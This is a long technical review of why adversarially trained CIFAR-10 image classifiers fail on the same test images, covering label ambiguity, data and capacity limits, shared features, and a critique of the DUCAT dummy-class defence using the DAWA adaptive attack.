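An attack counts as successful when the model's answer differs from the label of the original photograph. If that label was wrong, or if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows, a sensible answer can be counted as a failure. Good models would then fail on the same images whatever their training method, often with the same answer. People should also misread these images or disagree about them.

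Plain labelling errors are probably too rare to explain much. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates, from labels flagged by an algorithm and checked by people, that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong on average across ten datasets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. At the average rate, CIFAR-10 would have 330 wrong test labels, enough to account for 13% of the 2,471 images that defeated all 17 models in the count by Schwinn and colleagues. The real number is probably lower, because Bartoldson and colleagues put the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers at about 100%. Those classifiers would be unlikely to match nearly every label if hundreds were wrong, unless they had learned the same mistakes from the training set.

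Ambiguous images are more common. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR10H, which records the distribution of people's answers for every CIFAR-10 test image. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that people disagreed about more than a third of the images, compared with the quarter of the test set that defeated all 17 models. But that third includes images on which only one person disagreed with the rest.

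Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured how ambiguous each image is. If $\eta_j(x)$ is the share of people who choose class $j$ for image $x$, and $c$ is the official label, the label uncertainty is

$$u(x) = 1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{j \neq c} \eta_j(x).$$

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label, 1 if another class is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other class. An image labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog scores 0.7. Zhang and Evans found that the images leading classifiers get wrong have much higher scores than randomly chosen images. Robust accuracy also depended heavily on the score. Both findings fit the label explanation, but an image that confuses people may also be unusual, which would make it hard to learn even with a correct label.

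Zhang and Evans also estimated how robust any classifier could be. An attacker can fool a classifier on every image within the perturbation budget of one it misclassifies, so an imperfect classifier is most robust when few images lie that close to its mistakes. Earlier estimates allowed the mistakes to be on any images and gave limits far above the accuracy of real models. Zhang and Evans required the misclassified images to be about as ambiguous as those that current classifiers get wrong, which gave a much lower limit at a budget of 8/255. Their limit therefore assumes that future classifiers will make mistakes on similarly ambiguous images.

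A perturbation can also make a clear image ambiguous. To see how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the original images. An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

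By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For about 284 of these (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model's prediction, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else. The others no longer showed a clear object.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals, so they must have misclassified more than a tenth of the originals too. If they had also correctly classified all the images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

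The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. They could account for at most 29% of the 2,471 images that defeated all 17 models, and the 284 deceptive ones for at most about 11%. The invalid images could also make up at most 23% of the images that defeated all four of Wang and colleagues' models. These figures are rough, because the study used three raters from one team and attacks on a single model. A different perturbation might make other images unrecognisable. Attacks on less robust models probably make fewer images unrecognisable, since earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust.

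Many failures occur on valid images. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test, their model's accuracy rose only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The model still failed on 1,902 images that met the rule for being recognisable. But invalid images could matter more as models improve. If a future count found only 1,500 images that every model failed on, 727 would be almost half of them.

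### Too little data or too small a model

Perhaps the images that defeat every model can be classified correctly, but current models have too little training data or capacity to learn how. If so, most of these images should be unusual, with few similar examples in the training set, and better data and larger models should reduce their number.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the labels allow such a classifier to exist. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 of the 255 brightness levels. Between test images and training images of another class, the smallest distance was 0.220, or about 56 levels. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could turn two images into the same picture only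 if they were within 16 levels of each other.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Let $d_j(x)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest point of class $j$, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. If $x$ belongs to class $y$ and the classes are at least $2r$ apart, then $d_y(x) = 0$ and $d_j(x) \ge 2r$ for every other class. Changing the input by at most $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the altered input $x'$ satisfies

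$$d_y(x') \;\le\; r \;\le\; d_j(x').$$

A CIFAR-10 training image perturbed by up to 8/255 would be at most 8 levels from its correct class and at least 46 from any other class. Conflicting labels therefore don't prevent a classifier from being perfectly robust on these images.

The proof guarantees much less for new images, because the classifier depends on where each class lies and a finite training set contains only some of the points in each class. A test image may be 56 levels from the nearest training image of another class and even further from the nearest one of its own class. Assigning it the class of its nearest training image would then give the wrong answer even without an attack. The ℓ∞ distance also depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so two photographs can look alike and still be far apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee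 perfect accuracy on the whole population of images, though they expect close pairs from different classes to be rare.

Their result is also compatible with the human study. An altered image of a horse may look like another animal to people even if its pixel values are far from those of every real photograph of that animal. A classifier could still label the image "horse" and be scored as robust, even though people would label it differently.

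Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, calculated the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given dataset under attack. They look for groups of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same picture. Let $p_v$ be the weight of image $v$ in the dataset, and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. The best possible robust accuracy is

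$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every such group } e.$$

The last condition holds because the classifier gives the shared picture one set of class probabilities, which add up to 1. If two equally common images can become the same picture, a classifier can get them right at most half the time on average.

Dai and colleagues compared this optimum with models trained by TRADES, using 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 budget where the optimal error rate was close to zero, the trained WideResNet still had an error rate of about 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing among the three classes. Larger networks helped only a little at small budgets and not at all at large ones. The gap was also large on the full ten-class training set.

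These errors occur on training images, so a lack of training examples cannot be the whole cause. The networks may be unable to represent a good solution, or the training procedure may fail to find it. However, the comparison covers ℓ2 attacks, and some of the budgets are well above the customary 0.5. Yang and colleagues also found that their robust models were much less accurate on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved robustness.

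Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44.04% for the original PGD-AT model to 70.69%, 71.07% and then 73.71% for the model by Bartoldson and colleagues. Larger networks and better synthetic images account for much of the last increase. A network less than a third the size of the 70.69% model reached 71.59% with about the same amount of computation. These gains suggest that most shared failures do not come from a fixed set of impossible images, because more data and larger models would not remove such failures.

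Some images that once defeated every model in a group can now be classified correctly under attack. At least 32.3% of test images defeat all four models of Wang and colleagues, but the vision transformer by Wu and colleagues fails on only 25.03% under AutoAttack. So at least 7.3% of test images defeat all four models but not the transformer. The transformer therefore withstands AutoAttack on more than a fifth of the images that defeat all four, or at least 37% if those images make up 40% of the test set.

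Progress may still stop short of perfect accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and used the results to predict the loss of larger models. With perfect synthetic data, one of their formulas is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Increasing $N$ and $D$ shrinks the first two terms but leaves $E$. The fits put this remaining loss at 0.48 to 0.52 for perfect synthetic images and at about 0.55 for images from one of the best generators they used. Part of the floor therefore comes from imperfect data. The rest corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

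This limit is close to the 90.46% estimated for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as evidence that invalid images cause the remaining failures. The match could be a coincidence, because the prediction is based only on WideResNets and reaching human accuracy would take an estimated 10³⁰ or so arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model needed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that their model still ranked first among CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench two years after its release, which suggests that scaling further has not been easy.

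For different models to fail on the same images, they must share a gap, and the most obvious candidate for its source is the CIFAR-10 training set. A shortage of data or capacity alone does not explain the overlap. Synthetic data does not fully remove this gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model entirely on synthetic images and reached 71.7%, but the generators that made those images had learned from CIFAR-10.

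### The same features in every robust model

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to match the label, and robust if it still does so under the worst perturbation:

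$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

with $\rho$ and $\gamma$ both positive. Non-robust features meet only the first condition.

One of their experiments shows that such features carry real information. They perturbed each training image until a model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and trained a new network on the relabelled images. The network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

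Adversarial training discourages models from using these brittle patterns. If few robust patterns remain, models trained by different methods may learn the same ones. They would then fail on the same images, those where the shared patterns are weak or suggest another class, such as a photo of a cat against a background common in dog photos. The models should often predict the same wrong class, and a perturbation that alters a shared pattern should transfer between them.

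Robust and non-robust features overlap. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained a network on images relabelled in the same way, so that it would learn almost only non-robust features. They then tested it on five versions of CIFAR-10 constructed so that only a robust network's features were useful, and it scored between 21.4% and 38.8%. They conclude that many non-robust features are small pieces of larger, meaningful patterns, such as the whiskers of a cat. If so, an attack on a small piece can affect any model that uses it, even one that also recognises the larger pattern.

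Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust models learn much the same internal representations regardless of architecture, random starting point or training settings. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich retested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using four measures of similarity. On the full ImageNet dataset, representations became more similar as the models became more robust. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only the measure that compares which images each model places close together showed a significant trend.

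Their test with "inverted" images gave more consistent results. They altered a photograph until one model represented it almost exactly like a target image from another class. A second model will also treat the two images alike only if it relies on similar features. Agreement between models increased with robustness on all three datasets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks, an older convolutional design, largely ignored the same changes to an image, while ordinary networks of the two designs agreed less on which changes to ignore.

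Klabunde and colleagues found that robust models agreed with each other less often on unaltered photographs as their robustness increased, even though their features were similar. Differences in accuracy were too small to explain this. Much of the disagreement came from the last layer, which turns features into class scores. When the researchers replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet models with a newly trained one, the models agreed more often but lost some accuracy and robustness.

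This finding weakens the idea that robust models are nearly interchangeable, but it is little evidence about the images on which every model fails, because the models were compared without an attack. The comparison also counts two models as disagreeing when they give the same image different wrong labels, whereas a count of images that defeat every model treats both as failures.

Crawford and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a network with four identically trained copies. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks changed the copies' combined output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes involved. These attacks therefore exploited weaknesses that even identically trained networks hardly shared.

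They also searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the model by altering features that the copies shared. It averaged about 13/255 for the adversarially trained network and 3/255 for an ordinary one. The standard deviation for the adversarially trained network was about 6/255, so attacks on shared features would probably succeed within the usual budget on some images but not on most. Shared features would not explain an image that defeats every model by exploiting a different weakness in each.

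Another line of research studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others. If features $i$ and $j$ have directions $v_i$ and $v_j$, an activation $a_i$ adds $a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$ to the reading for feature $j$. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their small contributions add up to a wrong answer.

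Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small artificial networks in which they could calculate the best attack exactly. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. Networks trained on similar data developed similar arrangements, so similar training data could be enough to make attacks transfer.

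Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how adversarial training affects this overlap. In artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, adversarial training reduced superposition. Average interference was about twice as high in non-robust networks as in robust ones, but the arrangement of the features stayed much the same. In real ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly. They trained a second network to reconstruct each model's internal activity from a small number of features, and the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust models. They take this as a sign of less superposition but warn that the measure may be incomplete.

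Less interference could make attacks on robust models depend more on meaningful features, which other models also use. Models could also share the remaining interference if they arrange their features similarly. Neither study tested whether either effect makes different adversarially trained classifiers fail on the same images. The low transfer rates between robust ImageNet models at 4/255 suggest that any such effect is limited.

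The shared-features explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that an image lacks robust features is that robust models fail on it. A proper test would identify the features using one group of models, then use them to predict which images defeat another group.

### What changing the data, architecture or labels would show

The explanations overlap in practice. A blurry photo of a cat may have an uncertain label, resemble few training images and lack clear features, so the fact that every model fails on it does not show which of these is responsible. Changing one of these properties at a time would help, because the explanations then predict different results.

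| Change | If labels are the cause | If data and capacity are the cause | If shared features are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more varied training data | The shared failures fall only until the mislabelled and unrecognisable images remain | They keep falling, especially for unusual images | They fall only if the data teach the models different or more reliable features |
| Change the architecture but keep the data | Little changes | A more capable network classifies more images correctly, but gaps in the data still affect all networks | Little changes unless the new network uses different features |
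| Correct the test labels and exclude unrecognisable altered images | The shared failures fall at once, without retraining | Little changes | Little changes |

The label test would take the least work. CIFAR10H covers the same 10,000 images as the counts of shared failures, so researchers could check whether the images that every model fails on are the ones whose labels people disagree about. They could then show people the altered versions made for each model and drop the images that people can no longer recognise.

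The results of changing the training labels would be harder to interpret. Peterson and colleagues found that training on the full distribution of human answers made classifiers more robust. This might be because the new labels described ambiguous images better, or because less certain labels discourage overconfidence. Comparing the human labels with equally uncertain labels that spread the doubt over random classes would separate these effects.

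Most evidence on the effect of architecture comes from models without adversarial training. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures and found that changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the random starting point or training settings. If robust models share features regardless of design, architecture should make less difference to transfer between them. A fair test would use networks with similar robust accuracy, since a more robust network fails on fewer images and so has fewer failures that could overlap with another network's.

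Changing the training data is the clearest way to test whether shared failures come from missing examples or shared features. Researchers could train robust models on two sets of photographs with no images in common, collected from different sources, and test both groups on CIFAR-10. If models trained on different sets failed on the same images much less often than models trained on the same set, gaps in the common training data would be a likely cause. If the overlap stayed the same, those gaps could explain little of it. Checking the labels of the shared failures would then help to distinguish failures caused by ambiguous images from those caused by features that both groups had learned.

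## Whether the training objective is to blame

Wang and colleagues think that robust models share failures and lose accuracy on unaltered images because adversarial training requires a perturbed image to keep its original label. They relaxed this requirement during training, which appeared to improve accuracy both with and without an attack. In March 2026, however, an attack adapted to their method reduced its robust accuracy to well below that of ordinary adversarial training.

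### From shared failures to a shared objective

The argument has five steps:

1. Models trained by the four methods mostly fail on the same test images.
2. Altered images that fool one of these models usually fool the others.
3. The failures therefore do not come from a weakness in any one method or model.
4. The methods have in common the requirement that a perturbed image keep its original label.
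5. This requirement is therefore too strict, and forcing models to meet it causes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from about 95% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to between 78% and 83% for the four robust versions. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning an image and learning its perturbed copy are different tasks, and that a model that must treat them alike does worse at both.

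The measured overlap supports steps 1 and 3. Step 2 is weaker because fragile images can make transfer look common even when models share no perturbations. However, step 3 does not depend on step 2.

The main gap is between steps 4 and 5, because the four models also share their training images, labels, network design, perturbation budget and training schedule, and any of these could lead them to fail on the same images. To isolate the effect of the requirement, researchers would have to count the shared failures after dropping it and keeping everything else the same, or after keeping it and changing the other factors one at a time. Wang and colleagues counted them only for four losses that all include the requirement.

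Step 5 also combines two claims. A model can fail on an image under attack without misclassifying any unaltered image, so shared failures alone cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy. To explain that loss, the argument relies on earlier work suggesting that the requirement forces a model to draw complicated boundaries between classes, especially around images already close to another class. If so, easing the requirement for those images should raise clean accuracy.

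DAAT, a 2022 method in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, eases the requirement by adjusting the size of the training perturbation for each image. It has higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT (88.31% versus 82.92%) but lower AutoAttack accuracy (44.32% versus 46.74%). Easing the requirement may therefore improve accuracy on unaltered images while slightly reducing robustness, although the two results come from different papers and the training settings may differ.

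### Larger networks and more data under the same objective

Clean accuracy can also rise a long way while models are still required to give perturbed images their original labels. Wang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES has 79.67% clean accuracy and 47.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. The larger WideResNet-28-10 reaches 85.35% and 51.88% with the same method. With a million synthetic images and longer training, a network of that size reaches 91.12% and 63.35%. All three models were trained under this requirement, but the clean error rate fell by more than half from the first to the third, and robustness improved as well.

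The vision transformer by Wu and colleagues, also trained with TRADES, has higher clean accuracy on RobustBench than the ordinarily trained WideResNet. Ordinary training might do better still with the same transformer and data, so TRADES may still reduce clean accuracy.

*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to limited data and model capacity. This explanation fits these results better than the claim that the requirement is too strict for any model. The requirement could still be too strict for a small network with only 50,000 training images. Such a network might benefit from an easier task, which Wang and colleagues designed their remedy to provide.

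### How dummy classes work

The remedy, called DUCAT, adds a "dummy" class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs instead of 10. If a dummy class has the highest logit, the prediction is mapped to the corresponding real class. A perturbed image of a cat can therefore be classified as "dummy cat" and still count as a cat.

An ordinary training label puts all its weight on the correct class. DUCAT uses a "two-hot" soft label, which can divide the weight between the correct class and a dummy class paired with it. For an unaltered image, the correct class gets 0.75 and the dummy class gets 0.25. For a perturbed image, the dummy class gets all the weight.

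If $y$ is the correct class, $C$ is the number of real classes and $y+C$ is the dummy partner, the loss on an unaltered image $x$ and its perturbed copy $x'$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.75\log p_y(x) + 0.25\log p_{y+C}(x)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{y+C}(x'),$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$. On CIFAR-10, training starts as ordinary adversarial training and switches to this loss at epoch 105 of 130.

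The following invented logits show what can happen to one photograph of a cat. All the other outputs are lower.

| Version of the image | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Highest output | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 | Cat | Cat |
| Perturbation A | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | Dummy cat | Cat |
| Perturbation B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | Dog | Dog |

On the unaltered image, the model gives "cat" about three times the probability of "dummy cat", which matches the training label. Perturbation A makes "dummy cat" the top prediction, which the mapping correctly converts back to "cat". Perturbation B lowers both cat outputs enough that "dog" becomes the top prediction, so the answer is still wrong after the mapping.

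Under DUCAT, the perturbed cat must still be classified as a cat, but either of two outputs can count as that answer. Taking the higher logit of each pair turns the network back into a ten-class classifier with a slightly larger last layer, so its robust accuracy has the usual definition. DUCAT therefore cannot help with images whose content the perturbation has changed, like the 727 that Bartoldson and colleagues found. It can help only if having two outputs per class makes the right answer easier to learn.

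### The reported gains

Adding DUCAT to PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. The best of the 18 earlier methods that Wang and colleagues compared it with reached 53.65% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 70.71%, but AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 25.02% to 25.20%.

TRADES benefited least from DUCAT, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point and lowered its clean accuracy by about two points. Wang and colleagues think this is because the perturbations that TRADES uses in training may not form a distinct group that a dummy class can learn.

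These gains seemed to supply the missing experiment, because DUCAT changes the objective but keeps the same network, data and budget. They also implied that DUCAT could correctly classify some images that defeat all four conventional models. Under PGD-10, DUCAT with PGD-AT failed on 34.90% of test images. If all four conventional models fail on 40%, DUCAT must have been right on some of those images, amounting to at least 5.1% of the test set.

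However, an early version had already shown that such results can be misleading. It used hard labels, which put all the weight on the real class for unaltered images and on the dummy class for perturbed ones. Accuracy was very high on clean images and under PGD-10, but collapsed under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the PGD-10 perturbations used in training, and that a soft label was necessary to connect the two classes. The final labels differ from the hard ones only in putting a quarter of the weight for unaltered images on the dummy class.

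Making the switch at epoch 100 instead of 105 could also widen the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy to about 20 points.

### An attack that accounts for the dummy classes

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that AutoAttack pursues the wrong goal against DUCAT. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when any other output beats the true class, or

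$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The dummy partner counts as another output here, although the system later maps it back to the right answer. To change the final answer, the attack must make some other class beat both members of the pair:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+C}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+C\}} z_i < 0.$$

In the cat example, the first quantity is −2.5 for perturbation A and −1.1 for perturbation B. An attack that minimizes this quantity will select A, which is harmless. The second quantity is 1.5 for A and −0.3 for B, so it correctly identifies B as the successful attack.

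Once the model assigns an image to the dummy class paired with its correct class, AutoAttack counts the attack as successful and stops searching for a perturbation that would change the final prediction. DUCAT then maps the dummy class back to the correct class, so the image counts towards DUCAT's robust accuracy.

DAWA, the attack by Yu and colleagues, lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy partner together. It raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for each of these classes. The weight on the true class is

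$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+C})}},$$

and the dummy class gets $1-w$. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever output is currently higher, and the constant $c$ controls how sharply it switches between them. The basic version takes 100 steps. A longer version takes 1,000 and also aims at specific wrong classes.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean, no dummy classes | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps, with DUCAT | DAWA, 1,000 steps, with DUCAT |
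|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

All three models trained with dummy classes are less robust than models trained by the same methods without them. On CIFAR-100, the longer attack reduced their accuracy to between 10.55% and 17.33%, compared with about 25% for the conventional versions under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues did not test TRADES with DUCAT, a combination that had shown little gain earlier.

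The difference does not come from a longer search. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps, and DAWA did more damage to the PGD-AT version within three.

The comparison uses different attacks for models with and without dummy classes. But AutoAttack already suits a conventional model, whose prediction changes whenever any other class scores higher than the true one. A better attack would have to lower the conventional PGD-AT model's accuracy by another 17 points to reach 29.52%. For MART, the difference is about seven points.

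DUCAT therefore traded robustness for clean accuracy. With PGD-AT, it gained about six points on unaltered images and lost about 17 under attack. Conventional methods can do better. The comparison by Wang and colleagues includes VFD, a 2024 method that uses an accurate ordinary model to guide adversarial training. On the same type of network, VFD has 88.30% clean accuracy and 46.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is nearly as high as that of PGD-AT with DUCAT, and it is almost as robust as plain PGD-AT.

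Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation. The latest version of their paper dates from May 2025, ten months earlier.

### Whether an attacker could see the mapping

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They assume the attacker knows the network's design, parameters, gradients and training data, but not how the system maps dummy classes to real ones. The mapping runs outside the network, and the defender could shuffle the dummy classes so that their order does not reveal the pairs. An attacker would then have to work out the pairs by querying the system.

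But the pairs, of which CIFAR-10 has only ten, should be easy to find without any queries. Training teaches the network to give a quarter of the probability for an unaltered cat photograph to the cat class's dummy partner. An attacker with the parameters could run a few cat photographs through a copy of the network and see which output usually has the second-highest probability.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attack designed to avoid the dummy partner by targeting a randomly chosen class. With DUCAT, the PGD-AT model had 70.23% accuracy when the target was a real class and 70.77% when it was a dummy class. Both figures are higher than the 65.10% under untargeted PGD-10, so they concluded that targeting a different class would not make an attack more effective.

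This test is weak because it tries only one random wrong class per image, while a serious attacker would try all of them and keep any that worked. When the random target was a real class, the PGD-AT model's accuracy under attack was 73.02% without dummy classes and only 70.23% with them, even though DUCAT had improved its clean accuracy by almost six points. Consistency-AT showed the same pattern, while MART and TRADES did slightly better with DUCAT.

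Keeping the mapping secret also goes against the usual standard for testing defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) assume that a white-box attacker knows the network and "any necessary additional information". They advise researchers to attack the whole defence where possible and to use a loss that measures progress towards fooling it, but AutoAttack did neither against DUCAT.

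Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they studied. One of these replaced the usual activation function in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and their attack reduced the network's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. They found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, make a model less robust than adversarial training alone does. DUCAT also reduces robustness in this way.

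An earlier version of the dummy-class idea shows how much hiding the mapping from an attacker can inflate measured robustness. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) also gave each class an adversarial partner and mapped it back to the real class. Its CIFAR-10 model was tested with three versions of AutoAttack. Accuracy was 50.31% when the attacker knew only the parameters, 47.82% when the attacker knew that a mapping existed but had to guess its form, and 40.08% when the attacker used the exact mapping. Levi and Kontorovich consider the last attacker the least realistic, but they used it for their main results.

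### None-of-the-above classes

Some defences add a single extra class meaning "none of the above", so that the model can reject a suspicious image instead of misclassifying it. Ordinary attacks can fail against these defences much as they do against DUCAT, because they push an image out of its true class and into the extra one. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined how seven attacks on image classifiers and one on language classifiers fail against such a class. They then adapted the attacks and found that adding the class does not by itself solve the problem of adversarial examples.

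Allowing a model to reject inputs also changes what counts as a failure. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that studies usually don't penalize a model for rejecting a perturbed image. A model can then score well by rejecting many slightly perturbed images that it could have classified correctly. Chen and colleagues instead penalize rejecting a slightly perturbed image at least as much as rejecting a heavily perturbed one.

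A count of shared failures would be meaningless if refusals did not count as failures. A model that refused to answer whenever an image had been perturbed would never give a wrong answer under attack. Adding it to a set would therefore remove every image that all the other models fail on, except those it misclassified without a perturbation, even though it had classified none of the attacked images correctly. DUCAT avoids this problem because it always answers with a real class.

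### The case against the objective without DUCAT

Levi and Kontorovich provide better evidence about the training objective, because their main results come from an attack that uses the mapping. On a WideResNet-34-10, splitting the classes gave 95.01% clean accuracy, close to the 95.43% from ordinary training and far above the 85.10% from standard adversarial training. But accuracy under AutoAttack was only 40.08%, compared with 51.52% for standard adversarial training. Two general training aids, averaging the network's parameters and hiding parts of each image, contributed 2.21 points of the clean accuracy and 3.55 points of the robust accuracy.

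Giving perturbed images their own classes removed most of the drop in clean accuracy, which supports part of Wang and colleagues' argument, but it also made the model less robust. Levi and Kontorovich also varied the weight given to perturbed images in training. As it rose from 0.1 to 8, AutoAttack accuracy increased from 18.40% to 45.91% and clean accuracy fell from 96.81% to 92.56%. The trade-off persisted throughout this range, and robustness never matched that of standard adversarial training.

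They also explain why separate classes might be easier to learn. Suppose a model uses one yes-or-no classifier for each of $k$ classes, and the VC dimension $V$ measures how complex these classifiers can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between their error rates on $n$ training examples and on new data is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If each class splits into two parts that need classifiers only half as complex, the limit becomes

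$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{V/2 + \log(2k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

When $V$ is large, halving it affects the limit much more than doubling the number of classes does, so the limit falls by almost 30%. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker chooses how to perturb images before seeing any data. A white-box attacker studies the finished model and looks for perturbations that escape both parts of the class. Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge that their assumption is not entirely realistic.

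The attack by Yu and colleagues therefore refutes the claim that DUCAT improves robustness, so that claim no longer supports the argument against the training objective. The attack also removes any reason to think that DUCAT classifies always-failed images correctly under attack. DUCAT with PGD-AT fails on at least 70.48% of the test set, which could include every image on which all four conventional models fail.

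Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between those four models without dummy classes, so that finding holds. The requirement to keep the original label could still cause some of the shared failures, even if dummy classes don't fix them. Researchers could test this by training a model with a relaxed objective against perturbations that account for the mapping, then attacking it in the same way on the images that defeat every conventional model. If it classified many of them correctly and a conventional model of the same size did not, the original objective would be a likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

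## Whether combining robust models removes the shared failures

Combining several models might protect an image that no single model can, because the attacker needs one perturbation that defeats the combination instead of a separate one for each model. So far the gains have been small. Combining four adversarially trained networks raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points, because a single perturbation can fool nearly as many of the networks as separate attacks can.

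### Picking one model at random

The simplest combination picks one of $k$ models at random for each input. The attacker knows the models and the probability $\alpha_i$ of each, but not which one the system will pick. The worst-case error at an image is

$$r(x) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \,\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) \neq y\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if model $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The attacker has to commit to one perturbation, and the error is the total probability of the models it fools.

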